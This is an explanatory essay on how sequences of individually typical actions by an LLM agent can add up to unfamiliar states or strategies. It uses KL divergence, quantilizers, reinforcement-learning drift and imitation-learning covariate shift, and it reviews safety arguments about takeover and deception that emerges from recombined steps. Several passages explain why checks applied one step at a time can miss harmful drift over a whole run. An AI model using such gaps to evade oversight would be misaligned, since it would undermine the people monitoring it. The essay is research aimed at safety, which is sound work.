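# How ordinary actions by an AI agent can add up to unfamiliar states and strategies

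## The claim and the reassurance it answers

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking one action after another, receiving the result of each before it takes the next. In most current agents, a large language model, which is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, picks the actions. Some writers on AI safety hold that a network that repeats learned habits will stay close to what its training contained. Others answer that a long chain of habitual actions can lead to a situation that never came up in training, or add up to a plan that nobody showed the network.

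### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

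One of Bolin's examples is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. Filled out to ten steps, the task might go like this:

1. List the files in the project folder.
2. Read the README.
3. Search the code for its main components.
4. Open the server code.
5. Open the client code.
6. Write a diagram in a text format that a drawing tool can turn into a picture.
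7. Run the drawing tool, which fails because a package is missing.
8. Install the package.
9. Run the drawing tool again.
10. Insert the picture into the README and tell the user.

Any programmer would recognize every line. But by step 8 the prompt contains the output of seven earlier actions, so the agent's choice at that step depends on all of them. Step 8 also installs a package that stays on the computer after the task ends.

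The *policy* is the rule, here the trained network, that gives a probability to each possible next action given what has happened so far. A *typical action* is one to which the policy gives ordinary, not tiny, probability in the situation where the agent takes it. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one run, and its number of steps, $T$, is the horizon. If $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation that comes back, then

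$$\Pr(\text{trajectory}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $P$ describes the environment. Training shapes only $\pi$. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, stress that the environment's replies do not come from the model's distribution. They simplify the formula by treating each reply as fixed once the model has made its tool call, which leaves only the model's own choices in the product.

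What counts as one action is partly a matter of choice. A language model writes tokens (words or pieces of words), and a single command takes several. The exact wording of the diagram in step 6 may be very improbable even though writing *some* diagram at that point is ordinary. "Typical" is therefore most useful as a description of kinds of action, such as reading a file or rerunning a command that failed.

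### The reassurance

Beren Millidge states the reassurance clearly in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay that distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good action. A direct optimizer works out each answer from scratch. The standard example is a chess program that searches the tree of possible moves. With more computing time it searches deeper, and its choice isn't constrained by the moves it has made before. An amortized optimizer uses a network trained on a large set of situations and good responses, and the network generalizes from them in new situations. It is called "amortized" because most of the computation is done in training, and each later answer takes little.

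The two differ most when computing power is unlimited. The direct optimizer then finds the best solution to the problem, however strange, while the amortized one converges on the best statistical model of its training data. Millidge gives the example of asking a future GPT model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. However well it modelled internet text, the model would produce what people today would write if they were guessing at such a textbook. So Millidge expects behaviour in new situations "to concentrate around previous behaviour". If the data give little weight to unsafe outcomes, the main remaining danger is that the network generalizes wrongly and gives them too much weight.

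Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a narrower and stronger argument about networks that learn purely by imitating people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be easy to tell apart from a human, whereas its training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one. Their conclusion explicitly excludes long-term planners and agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and they regard both as a serious risk. This excludes many current language models, which developers put through reinforcement learning after the imitation stage.

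The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a related reassurance, which concerns the loop more than the network. They consider agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as plain sentences in a file, which a language model reads when it decides what to do next. We should be able to predict what such an agent does using everyday psychology, and they think this lowers the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control by roughly a factor of ten. The argument offers some assurance about what the agent is trying to do, but much less about where a long run of sensible-looking decisions will lead.

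The reassurance contains two claims, that the network does not search for an extreme optimum and that its conduct therefore stays near its training. One can accept either claim and doubt the other. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue that language models before reinforcement learning are dynamical systems and not optimizers, because they move from state to state without anything keeping their path directed at a goal. They gave frontier models, which had already been through reinforcement learning, the same questions and coding tasks, usually at least 30 times each, and split the errors into a part that was consistent across attempts and a part that varied. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the varying share became. They conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is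 some comfort to anyone who fears a hidden optimizer, but it is not evidence that conduct stays near training over long runs. Hägele and colleagues also point out that variance usually accumulates along a trajectory unless something corrects it.

In a postscript to the essay, Millidge allows that a direct optimizer might form across several linked passes through the network, when later passes read text that earlier passes wrote. Scratchpads and external memory exist to pass information along in this way. One reader added that people can simply build a searching system on top of a habitual one. Bolin's loop is a series of linked passes, so the pessimists' case starts from roughly the possibility that Millidge's postscript allows.

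### The pessimist claim

The worry is older than language-model agents. Cohen and Hutter answer six earlier arguments that imitators are dangerous, from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008 and 2023), Paul Christiano (2016), David Krueger (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Gwern Branwen (2022). Most of these arguments involve some part inside the network taking over its output. Other writing focused on how steps combine. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by the pseudonymous Veedrac, tells a story about paperclips and a plain text predictor, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disputed whether many modest reasoning steps, joined together, remain as safe as a single step. In one reader's summary of Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), general-purpose reasoning steps recombine into deception although none of them looks deceptive in isolation. However, the summary assumes a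 system that is good at exploiting useful facts, so the recombination is not blind.

As premises and a conclusion, the claim runs:

1. An agent takes many actions in one run, and each depends on a history that its earlier actions helped to produce.
2. Every action in a run can be typical, given the history at that point.
3. The typicality of each action does not limit how unusual the whole run can be. A sequence of typical actions can reach a state that training would almost never have produced, or can carry out a plan that no training example contained.
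4. Long tasks with unforeseen obstacles give agents many occasions to produce such sequences.
5. Good conduct in the situations that training covered is weak evidence about conduct in situations far from them.

An agent that samples only typical actions may still end up far from its training, and developers cannot rule this out by checking that each step looks normal.

The first two premises follow almost directly from the description of the loop, and most of the disagreement is about the third. *Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), provides some experimental support for it. The team compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, measuring how far the two models' probabilities differed at each token of text the trained model had written. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method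 and at more than 98% with another, yet the trained models solved far more problems. When the team swapped a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the original model's answers, the original model's scores progressively rose to the trained model's level. The reverse swap eliminated the gain. Where the models did differ, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible.

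So a run can consist almost entirely of steps the original model would readily have taken and still reach a result it seldom reaches. But in this experiment, a reward had selected the few steps that mattered. The result therefore supports the premise that ordinary steps can add up to an unusual outcome, but not the stronger idea that they will do so when nothing selects them.

Barnett and Gillen (2024) give the fullest argument for the premise about long tasks in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They consider work on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list the obstacles in advance, and there could be arbitrarily many, so a system that succeeds cannot have memorized a strategy for each and must work strategies out as it goes. The argument is conditional because it assumes a system that can do such work. In January 2024, Barnett and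 Gillen thought that the models of the time, such as GPT-4, were useful mostly on tasks similar to their training. Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, likewise places most of the danger in later systems that would differ systematically from today's language models. A pessimist can therefore expect catastrophe and still accept much of the reassurance about current agents.

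### Three meanings of "novel"

The conclusion's plausibility depends heavily on what "far from its training" means. Barnett and Gillen use "novel" for a loose scale that runs from copying training data, through previously unseen Go strategies, to inventing special relativity from scratch, and the word covers at least three different things.

An *unseen state* is a situation that never occurred in training but is of a kind that training produced. The claim is trivially true of unseen states. By step 4 of the README task, the prompt holds the contents of a particular project in a particular order, which almost certainly matched no training example. The same is true of most single replies to most users. This is not alarming, because networks are trained to handle unseen cases of a familiar kind.

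An *improbable state* is a situation that training would almost never have produced, even with far more data. Suppose the package in step 8 will not install, and 200 commands later the agent is working on a half-broken machine with a prompt full of its own failed repairs. A human programmer would have asked a colleague long before then. To argue that an agent will reach such states, one has to show that its state distribution (how often each situation occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment) differs from that of the people who supplied the training examples, so that a situation that was very rare for them is not rare for the agent. This may well be true, but it does not follow from the length of the run alone. An agent that notices trouble and returns to a clean copy of the project could run for a very long time without reaching an improbable state.

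An *undemonstrated strategy* is a plan that no training example contained but the agent carries out competently. This meaning matters most to pessimists and is the most contested. Branwen imagines a text imitator that takes its own recent output for the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its end. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can describe a takeover of a story-world but cannot write a plan that would work in the real one, so a faithful imitator of those authors could not either. A pessimist can object that a workable plan might consist of parts that many different people wrote down, in an arrangement that none of them thought of. The two sides disagree about whether sampling would find that arrangement without a reward or a search to pick it out.

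The well-known examples of new strategies do not settle this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against one of the best human players. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it proved pivotal in AlphaGo's win. It was certainly outside normal human play, but the reassurance was never about programs like AlphaGo, which searches ahead and which Millidge describes as having a core of direct optimization guided by learned habits.

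Measurements on language models are more relevant, though also indirect. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each of a large set of problems, before and after reinforcement learning. In their six main comparisons, problems that only the reward-trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. One model solved 48 new problems after training but no longer solved 175 others. A smaller model outside the main group did better, with new problems making up about 10% of its successes, but it also lost more than it gained. These results somewhat support the reassurance, at least for reward training at that scale. They are indirect because whether a problem is newly solved doesn't show whether the method was new. The models were also small, mostly between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

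### Why "outside the support" is a poor test

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. For language models, we can't usefully define a novel outcome as one outside the support, or the reassurance as a promise that agents stay inside it. The last stage of the network is a function called a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and never assigns exactly zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, every token then has some probability, and so does every finite text that the generation rules permit. At step 1 of the README task, the support includes a command that wipes the disk and a correct proof of almost anything.

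Deployed systems usually cut off the least likely tokens, which gives some texts a probability of zero. In the default settings that Lin and colleagues list, one family of models samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and another considers at most 20 candidates for each token. But an engineer can move the cutoff by changing one number, so it reveals little about what the network learned. The cutoff also applies to one token at a time, so a very unusual run can consist entirely of tokens that pass it.

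It is more useful to ask how probable an outcome is than whether it is possible. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that the original model succeeded on 12% of single attempts and the reward-trained model on 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved every puzzle. The original model could therefore already produce a correct solution to each one, but anyone relying on a single attempt would have seen the two models perform very differently.

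Probability needs careful handling too, because any exact trajectory becomes improbable if it is long enough. Suppose the agent takes an action with probability one half at each of the ten steps. That precise run has a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and nothing odd has happened. A hundred such steps give less than one chance in $10^{30}$. For this reason Lin and colleagues reject a fixed cutoff and compare each trajectory with what is usual for its length. Another remedy is to ask about a kind of end state, such as "the package is installed" or "the agent has deleted the user's files", and to add up the probability of every trajectory that leads there. This suits the pessimist claim better, since the claim is about where runs end up and not about the exact route. (The same arithmetic has a counterpart for small *shifts* in probability, whose total over a run a quantity called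 KL divergence measures.)

### New and harmful are separate questions

A new state can be harmless, though people discussing the claim often assume it is dangerous. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, was new and hurt nobody. Harm can also come from familiar mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder while cleaning up, which programmers have done for decades and an agent can do too. If the concern is harm, a familiar mistake on an important machine may deserve more attention than an unfamiliar state in a test environment.

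Lin and colleagues treat the two questions separately, using the model's probabilities to determine how likely a trajectory is and a separate judge to decide whether it is unsafe. Because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, they expect unsafe behaviour mostly in unlikely branches, and they built a search procedure to reach those branches. The pessimist claim, however, concerns runs in which no step was unlikely. Both kinds of harm may exist, and a search that ranks branches by improbability could miss the second kind altogether.

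A pessimist needs a further premise to conclude that novelty will lead to harm. Barnett and Gillen's is that training on outward behaviour specifies an AI's goals very imprecisely, so in unfamiliar situations the system will probably pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Someone who rejects that premise can accept all five numbered premises and still expect most strange end states to be useless or merely odd.

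## How small probabilities accumulate over many steps

Arithmetic partly explains how typical actions can add up to a very unusual run. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is the most likely outcome of every toss, so 100 heads in a row is the most likely single sequence. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-23}$, so in practice nobody will ever see it, but it is still some 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. There is only one way to get 100 heads and there are more than $10^{28}$ ways to get exactly 60, so almost all the probability lies with sequences that contain roughly 60 heads. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

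Information theorists call the sequences that a random source tends to produce its *typical set*, and they define it using surprise. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\ln(1/p)$, measured in nats. This coin's average surprise per toss, called its entropy, is about 0.67 nats, and a sequence is typical if its own average is close to that. A sequence of 100 heads averages only 0.51 nats, so it is atypical because it is too predictable. The typical set is also a small fraction of the possible sequences. With 1,000 tosses, the sequences with between 550 and 650 heads hold about 99.9% of the probability but make up fewer than one in a thousand of all possible sequences.

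Unlike coin tosses, a language model's tokens each depend on everything before them. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the result still holds. In a long text sampled from a model, the average surprise per token is almost certainly close to the average entropy of the distributions the tokens were drawn from. Texts with this property are a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts of the same length. The proof requires only that nonzero token probabilities stay above some fixed minimum, as they do in practical models.

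This gives the reassurance some mathematical support, since a model that samples from a fixed policy does not range freely over everything it could write. But the theorem compares each token with the model's own probabilities at that point in the text. An agent 200 commands into a botched repair can keep writing text that is typical for it, given the record of that repair in its prompt. Finding out whether the agent's situation is unusual requires comparing the agent with something else.

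### KL divergence and the chain rule

The usual comparison is with a *base policy*, written $\beta$, which serves as the reference and is usually a model of human behaviour. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how strongly the behaviour of a policy $\pi$ gives it away as different from $\beta$. After a history $h$, it is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta \mid h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\beta(a \mid h)}$$

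An observer who knows both policies can use the actions as evidence of which one is acting. An action that is twice as likely under $\pi$ as under $\beta$ is evidence for $\pi$, with a weight of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The KL divergence is the average weight of evidence per action when $\pi$ is acting. An observer who starts at even odds and gathers 3 nats ends with odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of $\pi$. The divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical at that point, and infinite if $\pi$ sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under $\beta$.

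For a whole run, write $\Pr_\pi(\tau)$ and $\Pr_\beta(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under each policy. Each is a product of action probabilities and environment replies. If both policies run in the same environment, the replies have the same probability in both products, and they cancel in the ratio:

$$\ln \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_\beta(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

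Averaging both sides over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces gives the chain rule:

$$D(\Pr\nolimits_\pi \,\|\, \Pr\nolimits_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} D(\pi \,\|\, \beta \mid h_t) \right]$$

The divergence of the whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves this for agents that act over several turns. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) gives the general rule for any pair of joint distributions.

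The average runs over histories that $\pi$ itself reaches, so it weights the divergence in each situation by how often the agent gets there. In the README task, suppose the base policy reacts to the missing package by installing it half the time and asking the user otherwise, while the agent installs it 60% of the time. The divergence at that point is about 0.02 nats. If only half of the agent's runs hit the missing package, this adds 0.01 nats to the total. An agent could also behave very differently from the base policy in a situation that it enters once in a thousand runs, at a divergence of 5 nats, and add only 0.005 nats. A small total therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves normally everywhere.

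### A walker with a slight tilt

A random walk shows how quickly small divergences can add up. A walker stands on a line and steps left or right, with probability 0.5 each. A second walker has a *tilt*, meaning a small, consistent shift of its action probabilities in one direction, and steps right with probability 0.55. The divergence per step is

$$0.55 \ln \frac{0.55}{0.5} + 0.45 \ln \frac{0.45}{0.5} \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

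Both steps remain ordinary for both walkers. But the tilted walker moves an average of a tenth of a step to the right each time, so after $T$ steps its average distance from the start is $0.1\,T$. The fair walker has no preferred direction, and its position has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}$. Since the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps and the random scatter only with its square root, the drift eventually exceeds the scatter.

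| Steps | Average position of the tilted walker | Standard deviation of the fair walker | Total divergence (nats) | Chance that the fair walker gets at least that far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 50 | 12.5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | less than 1 in $10^{23}$ |

The tilted walker, which steps in its favored direction with probability 0.55, is on average 10 standard deviations from the start after 10,000 steps. Its final position leaves almost no doubt that it is tilted, but someone who reviewed only 100 of its steps would have gathered about half a nat of evidence, enough to move even odds to about 1.6 to 1. If the probability were 0.505, the walker would need a million steps to get 10 standard deviations out.

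How much this matters for a real agent depends on what counts as a step. Over 300 tool calls, a tilt of this size moves the walker about 1.7 standard deviations, which is noticeable but not extraordinary. If each token counts as a step, the same run may have tens of thousands of steps, but many tokens are nearly forced, such as those in the second half of a file name, and leave little room for a tilt.

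The example also depends on the tilt always being in the same direction. A walker that favours the right on odd steps and the left on even ones diverges from the fair walker by the same 0.005 nats a step and 50 nats in total, but on average it ends up where it started. Divergence makes an unusual end state possible, but the deviations also need a common direction to reach it.

A consistent tilt doesn't always accumulate either. Suppose that at every step something also pulls both walkers 1% of the way back towards the start, much as an agent might keep returning to a clean copy of the project. The tilted walker's average position then settles 10 steps from the start. The fair walker's standard deviation is about 7 steps, so the tilted walker's average stays about 1.4 standard deviations out, however long they walk. The divergence between the two trajectories still keeps growing, because each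 step gives an observer more evidence about which walker they are watching.

### How much divergence an unlikely event needs

The total divergence does set a limit on how likely a rare event can become. Let $E$ be any event that either happens in a run or doesn't, such as "the agent has deleted the user's files", and let $K$ be the total divergence between the two policies' trajectories. An observer who learns only whether $E$ happened has less evidence than one who sees the whole run, so the divergence between these yes-or-no summaries is at most $K$. With $p = \pi(E)$ and $b = \beta(E)$,

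$$p \ln \frac{p}{b} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-b} \le K$$

Splitting the logarithms gives

$$p \ln \frac{1}{b} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1}{1-b} - \left[ p \ln \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1}{1-p} \right] \le K$$

The term in square brackets is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, which is never more than $\ln 2$. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is

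$$\pi(E) \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln (1/\beta(E))}$$

Suppose the base policy deletes the user's files in one run out of a million, so the denominator is 13.8. With a total divergence of 1 nat, the agent can delete them in at most 12% of runs, and with 5 nats, in at most 41%. Above about 13.1 nats, the bound exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. For the walkers, let $E$ be the event of ending at least 1,000 steps to the right. The bound on the tilted walker's probability of $E$ is then 95%, and the true probability is about one half.

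The bound is loose when the divergence is small. Even if the two policies are identical, it allows the one-in-a-million event a probability of 5%. The unsimplified inequality is tighter in that range. At larger divergences, the bound is close to the probability a policy can actually reach. For example, if an engineer runs the base policy repeatedly in a sandbox and keeps only the first run in which $E$ happens, this procedure always produces $E$, and its divergence from the base policy is exactly $\ln(1/\beta(E))$. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 13.8 nats. Spread over 10,000 steps, it averages 0.0014 nats per step, the same divergence as moving a fair coin from 50% to 52.6%.

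Small divergences add up, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to keep an agent safe by checking one step at a time. If a developer allows at most 0.01 nats of divergence per step, the total can pass 13.1 nats after about 1,300 steps, and beyond that point the bound no longer limits a one-in-a-million event. A limit on the total would avoid this, but it has to be low. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds that a fairly tight limit is necessary when the base policy is itself a learned imitator. A total of 13 nats does not mean the agent will delete files, since the divergence could just as well come from a preference for shorter sentences.

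### Quantilizers

KL divergence is an average, so it can be modest even when one rare outcome has become far more likely. A *quantilizer* limits how much more likely any outcome can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a compromise between an agent that copies people and one that maximizes a goal, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* summarizes the idea. The agent ranks the base policy's possible actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks from those at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy.

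The remaining actions had a total probability of $q$ and now have a total probability of 1, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. Carey (2019) states as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. The same factor limits the increase in every kind of expected harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. As MIRI explains, an agent that picks from the best 10% of actions has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base policy, and for an agent that picks from the best 1%, the limit is 100 times.

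The quantilizer's limit is far stricter than a limit on KL divergence. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% diverges from the base policy by $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. With only a KL limit of 4.6 nats, an event that is one in a million under the base policy could have a probability of up to 38%. Under the quantilizer, its probability is at most one in ten thousand.

The guarantee covers a single choice, but agents make many. If an agent quantilizes separately at each step, each step can multiply a trajectory's probability by $1/q$, so over $T$ steps the factor can reach $(1/q)^T$. In the ten-step README task, picking from the best 10% at each step raises the limit on this factor from 10 to as much as 10 billion. If the agent instead ranks complete policies and picks one from the best 10% at the start, the limit stays at 10 however long the task lasts.

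Taylor gave an example with two rounds. In each round the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and the base policy names numbers uniformly at random. An agent that quantilizes each round separately with $q = 1/8$ always names two numbers above 0.875, which the base policy does once in 64 attempts. An agent that quantilizes the pair chooses from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. If harm occurs exactly when both numbers are above 0.875, the first agent multiplies the expected harm by 64 and the second by at most 8.

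The large factor appears only because the harm depends on a combination. If each round did separate harm and the two amounts added up, quantilizing round by round would keep the limit at 8. Much everyday damage adds up roughly this way. Taylor warned, however, that the assumption can fail completely, and imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with equal probability under the base policy. A second computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as software. Every trade is ordinary and harmless on its own, but one particular sequence is the source code of a hostile AI. Taylor did not think a step-by-step quantilizer would produce this sequence, and it has no reason to, but the example was meant to show that a safety guarantee can't simply assume that harm adds up.

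In most tasks the rounds also depend on each other, because an action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for this case in 2018, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which GreaterWrong's *Mild Optimization*, an index of writing on agents that hold back from full optimization, lists beside Taylor's. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a setting in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be how often state $s$ occurs when $\pi$ runs, with later steps counting for less. Kosoy's agent looks for the policy that maximizes

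$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta \, \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\beta(s)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets how much caution the agent shows. The second term penalizes a policy for its most over-visited state. An agent may take a rare action without penalty if it leads to places where the base policy often goes anyway, and a series of common actions becomes expensive if it leads somewhere new. That is much closer to what the pessimist claim is about than any test of single actions.

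Kosoy proved that such a policy needs no memory of how it reached its present state, and that a computer can find one in time polynomial in the size of the problem. These results assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent knows how the environment behaves, and that harm still adds up, though now state by state. One could put Taylor's trading program into this form by making the whole record part of the state, but there would then be about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states, so even polynomial time would be impractically long.

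Carey tested quantilizing over whole policies in three simulated environments: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. People played each one, and Carey ranked the recorded runs by a flawed measure of success, then trained networks to imitate the best ones. Agents that learned to maximize the flawed measure exploited it and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them in all three environments. Choosing from the top 1% clearly helped the hopping robot, but in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than networks that imitated every recording. Carey points out that such networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the mathematical guarantee need not hold exactly for them.

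Selecting among whole runs is also difficult when an agent acts in the real world. Picking from the best 1% requires roughly a hundred runs to choose from, or a very good way of predicting how a plan will turn out. A developer can have an agent attempt a coding problem a hundred times in a sandbox, but can't have it negotiate the same contract a hundred times. Choosing step by step is much easier, which is one reason to expect it in practice despite its weaker guarantee.

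### Token ratios and state ratios

Small steps also add up to a large total when language models are trained. In reinforcement learning, an older copy of the network usually generates a batch of answers, and the training program then updates the current copy several times on that batch, so the two copies slowly diverge. To correct for this, the widely used method GRPO computes a ratio for each token, dividing its probability under the current copy by its probability under the older one. A ratio of 1 means that both copies give the token the same probability.

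In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) also measured the state ratio. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus every token so far. The state ratio compares how likely each copy was to reach that state, and it equals the product of all the earlier token ratios. At points sampled at random throughout a GRPO training run, the token ratios stayed fairly stable from the start to the end of an answer, but the state ratios moved steadily further from 1 at later positions.

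Cai and colleagues also calculated how fast this should happen in a simplified model. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the state ratio after $t$ tokens has a variance of $e^{t\sigma^2} - 1$. If the token ratios typically lie within 2% of 1, this variance is about 0.5 after 1,000 tokens and nearly 3,000 after 20,000 tokens, the longest answer they allowed. At that point a few texts have become far more likely under the current copy, and most others less likely.

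To deal with the drift, Cai and colleagues replaced the token ratio with one that takes the preceding tokens into account, and they tightened the permitted range at later positions. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 41.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, against 27.7% with GRPO, whose training eventually collapsed. This suggests that the drift has consequences, but the evidence is indirect because the new method doesn't use the exact state ratio, which is the full product of the token ratios. It takes the $t$-th root of that product, which turns it into an average. When Cai and colleagues used the full product, it was too noisy to be useful and training became unstable.

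A state ratio far from 1 also doesn't mean that the text was strange, since two copies can differ enormously in how likely they are to write one exact 20,000-token proof and still be equally likely to prove the theorem. The copies in this experiment were closely related, and the agents had no tools. Cai and colleagues do show, in a training run of a real model, that a check on single tokens can find no problem at any point while the total drifts, just as the walker's position can drift while each step stays small.

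Drift can also build up over successive rounds of training if each round limits divergence only from the previous round's model. Suppose a fair coin's probability of heads rises by five percentage points each round. The coin then diverges from the previous round's coin by at most about 0.011 nats per toss. After eight rounds it lands heads 90% of the time, and its divergence from the original coin is 0.37 nats per toss, more than thirty times the largest single change. To limit the total drift over many rounds, a developer has to keep the original model as the reference.

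### When nothing shifts

Every large effect so far has come from a difference between two policies. Suppose instead that the two policies are identical. Developers train an agent *on-policy*, meaning on situations that its own actions produced. They then freeze the network and run it in the same environment, with the same mix of tasks, sampling settings and number of steps.

The starting situations have the same distribution as in training. If the histories before step $t$ do too, then so do the actions, because the policy is the same, and so do the replies, because the environment is the same. The histories before step $t+1$ therefore match as well, and the argument repeats to the end of the run. The total divergence is zero, so every state, including the improbable ones, is exactly as likely as it was in training, however many steps the agent takes.

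The network keeps changing until the end of training, so its final version differs slightly from the earlier versions that produced most of the training runs. Even if the agent did not change at all, customers can see behaviour that no developer has observed, because the agent runs many more times for customers than it did in training. If a state comes up once in a million runs, 10,000 training runs will probably never include it, while 10 million customer runs will include it about ten times.

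The state distribution itself can therefore shift only if at least one of the conditions fails. One possible failure is a copying error, where a network trained on people's recorded work reproduces their habits only approximately.

A new environment can also lead the agent into unfamiliar states without any change in its policy. Suppose that package installations failed 1% of the time in training, and that the agent now works on a machine without an internet connection, where they always fail. The divergence between its policy and the one in training is still zero, but the probabilities of the environment's responses no longer cancel in the ratio, and each failed installation adds $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, to the ratio's logarithm. Three failures in a row, which had a one-in-a-million chance in training if failures were independent, are now certain.

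A longer run can also lead to unfamiliar states, even when the individual steps have no tilt. After 10,000 steps, a fair random walker is commonly 100 steps from the start, a position it could not have reached in a run of 50. Cai and colleagues point out that every token in a text extends the state, so no single distribution describes the states at all positions, and a model that writes past the lengths it trained on is in states that training never produced. Rare accidents also become more likely over a longer run. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, the risk is 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000.

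The last possibility is a tilt, meaning a consistent shift in the probabilities toward certain outcomes. Reward training adds a tilt deliberately, as does generating many runs and keeping the best. Changing the sampling settings can add one by accident. For example, developers often set language models to always choose the most likely outcome so that their output is repeatable. With the same setting, a program that imitates a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would produce 100 heads in 100 tosses, every time. Its divergence from the original coin is 0.51 nats per toss, or 51 nats over 100 tosses.

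## How imperfect copies drift away from their demonstrations

The simplest way to train an agent from examples is *behaviour cloning*. An expert, either a person or a stronger program, does a task many times, and each situation and action is recorded. A training program then adjusts a network until it predicts the expert's action in each recorded situation. The network never acts during this training, so its training data contains only situations that the expert's actions led to. Once the network runs by itself, its own actions lead to the next situation, which may be one that the recordings don't contain. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*. An imperfect copy can cause it even if nothing else changes after the demonstrations, such as the environment or the length of the run.

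### From one slip to the next

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a steering program for the racing game Super Tux Kart on recordings of a human player. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls off. Drift on such a track can build up like this:

1. In a bend, the copy steers a little less sharply than the human would have.
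2. The kart ends up nearer the edge than the human ever drove.
3. No recorded image shows the track from there, so the copy's steering is partly a guess, and the next error is larger.
4. The kart moves further from the human's line and goes over the edge.

More recordings did not reduce the number of falls. The human's laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. Something similar happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. A copy that ended up right against an obstacle often got stuck there, because the expert had never been in that position.

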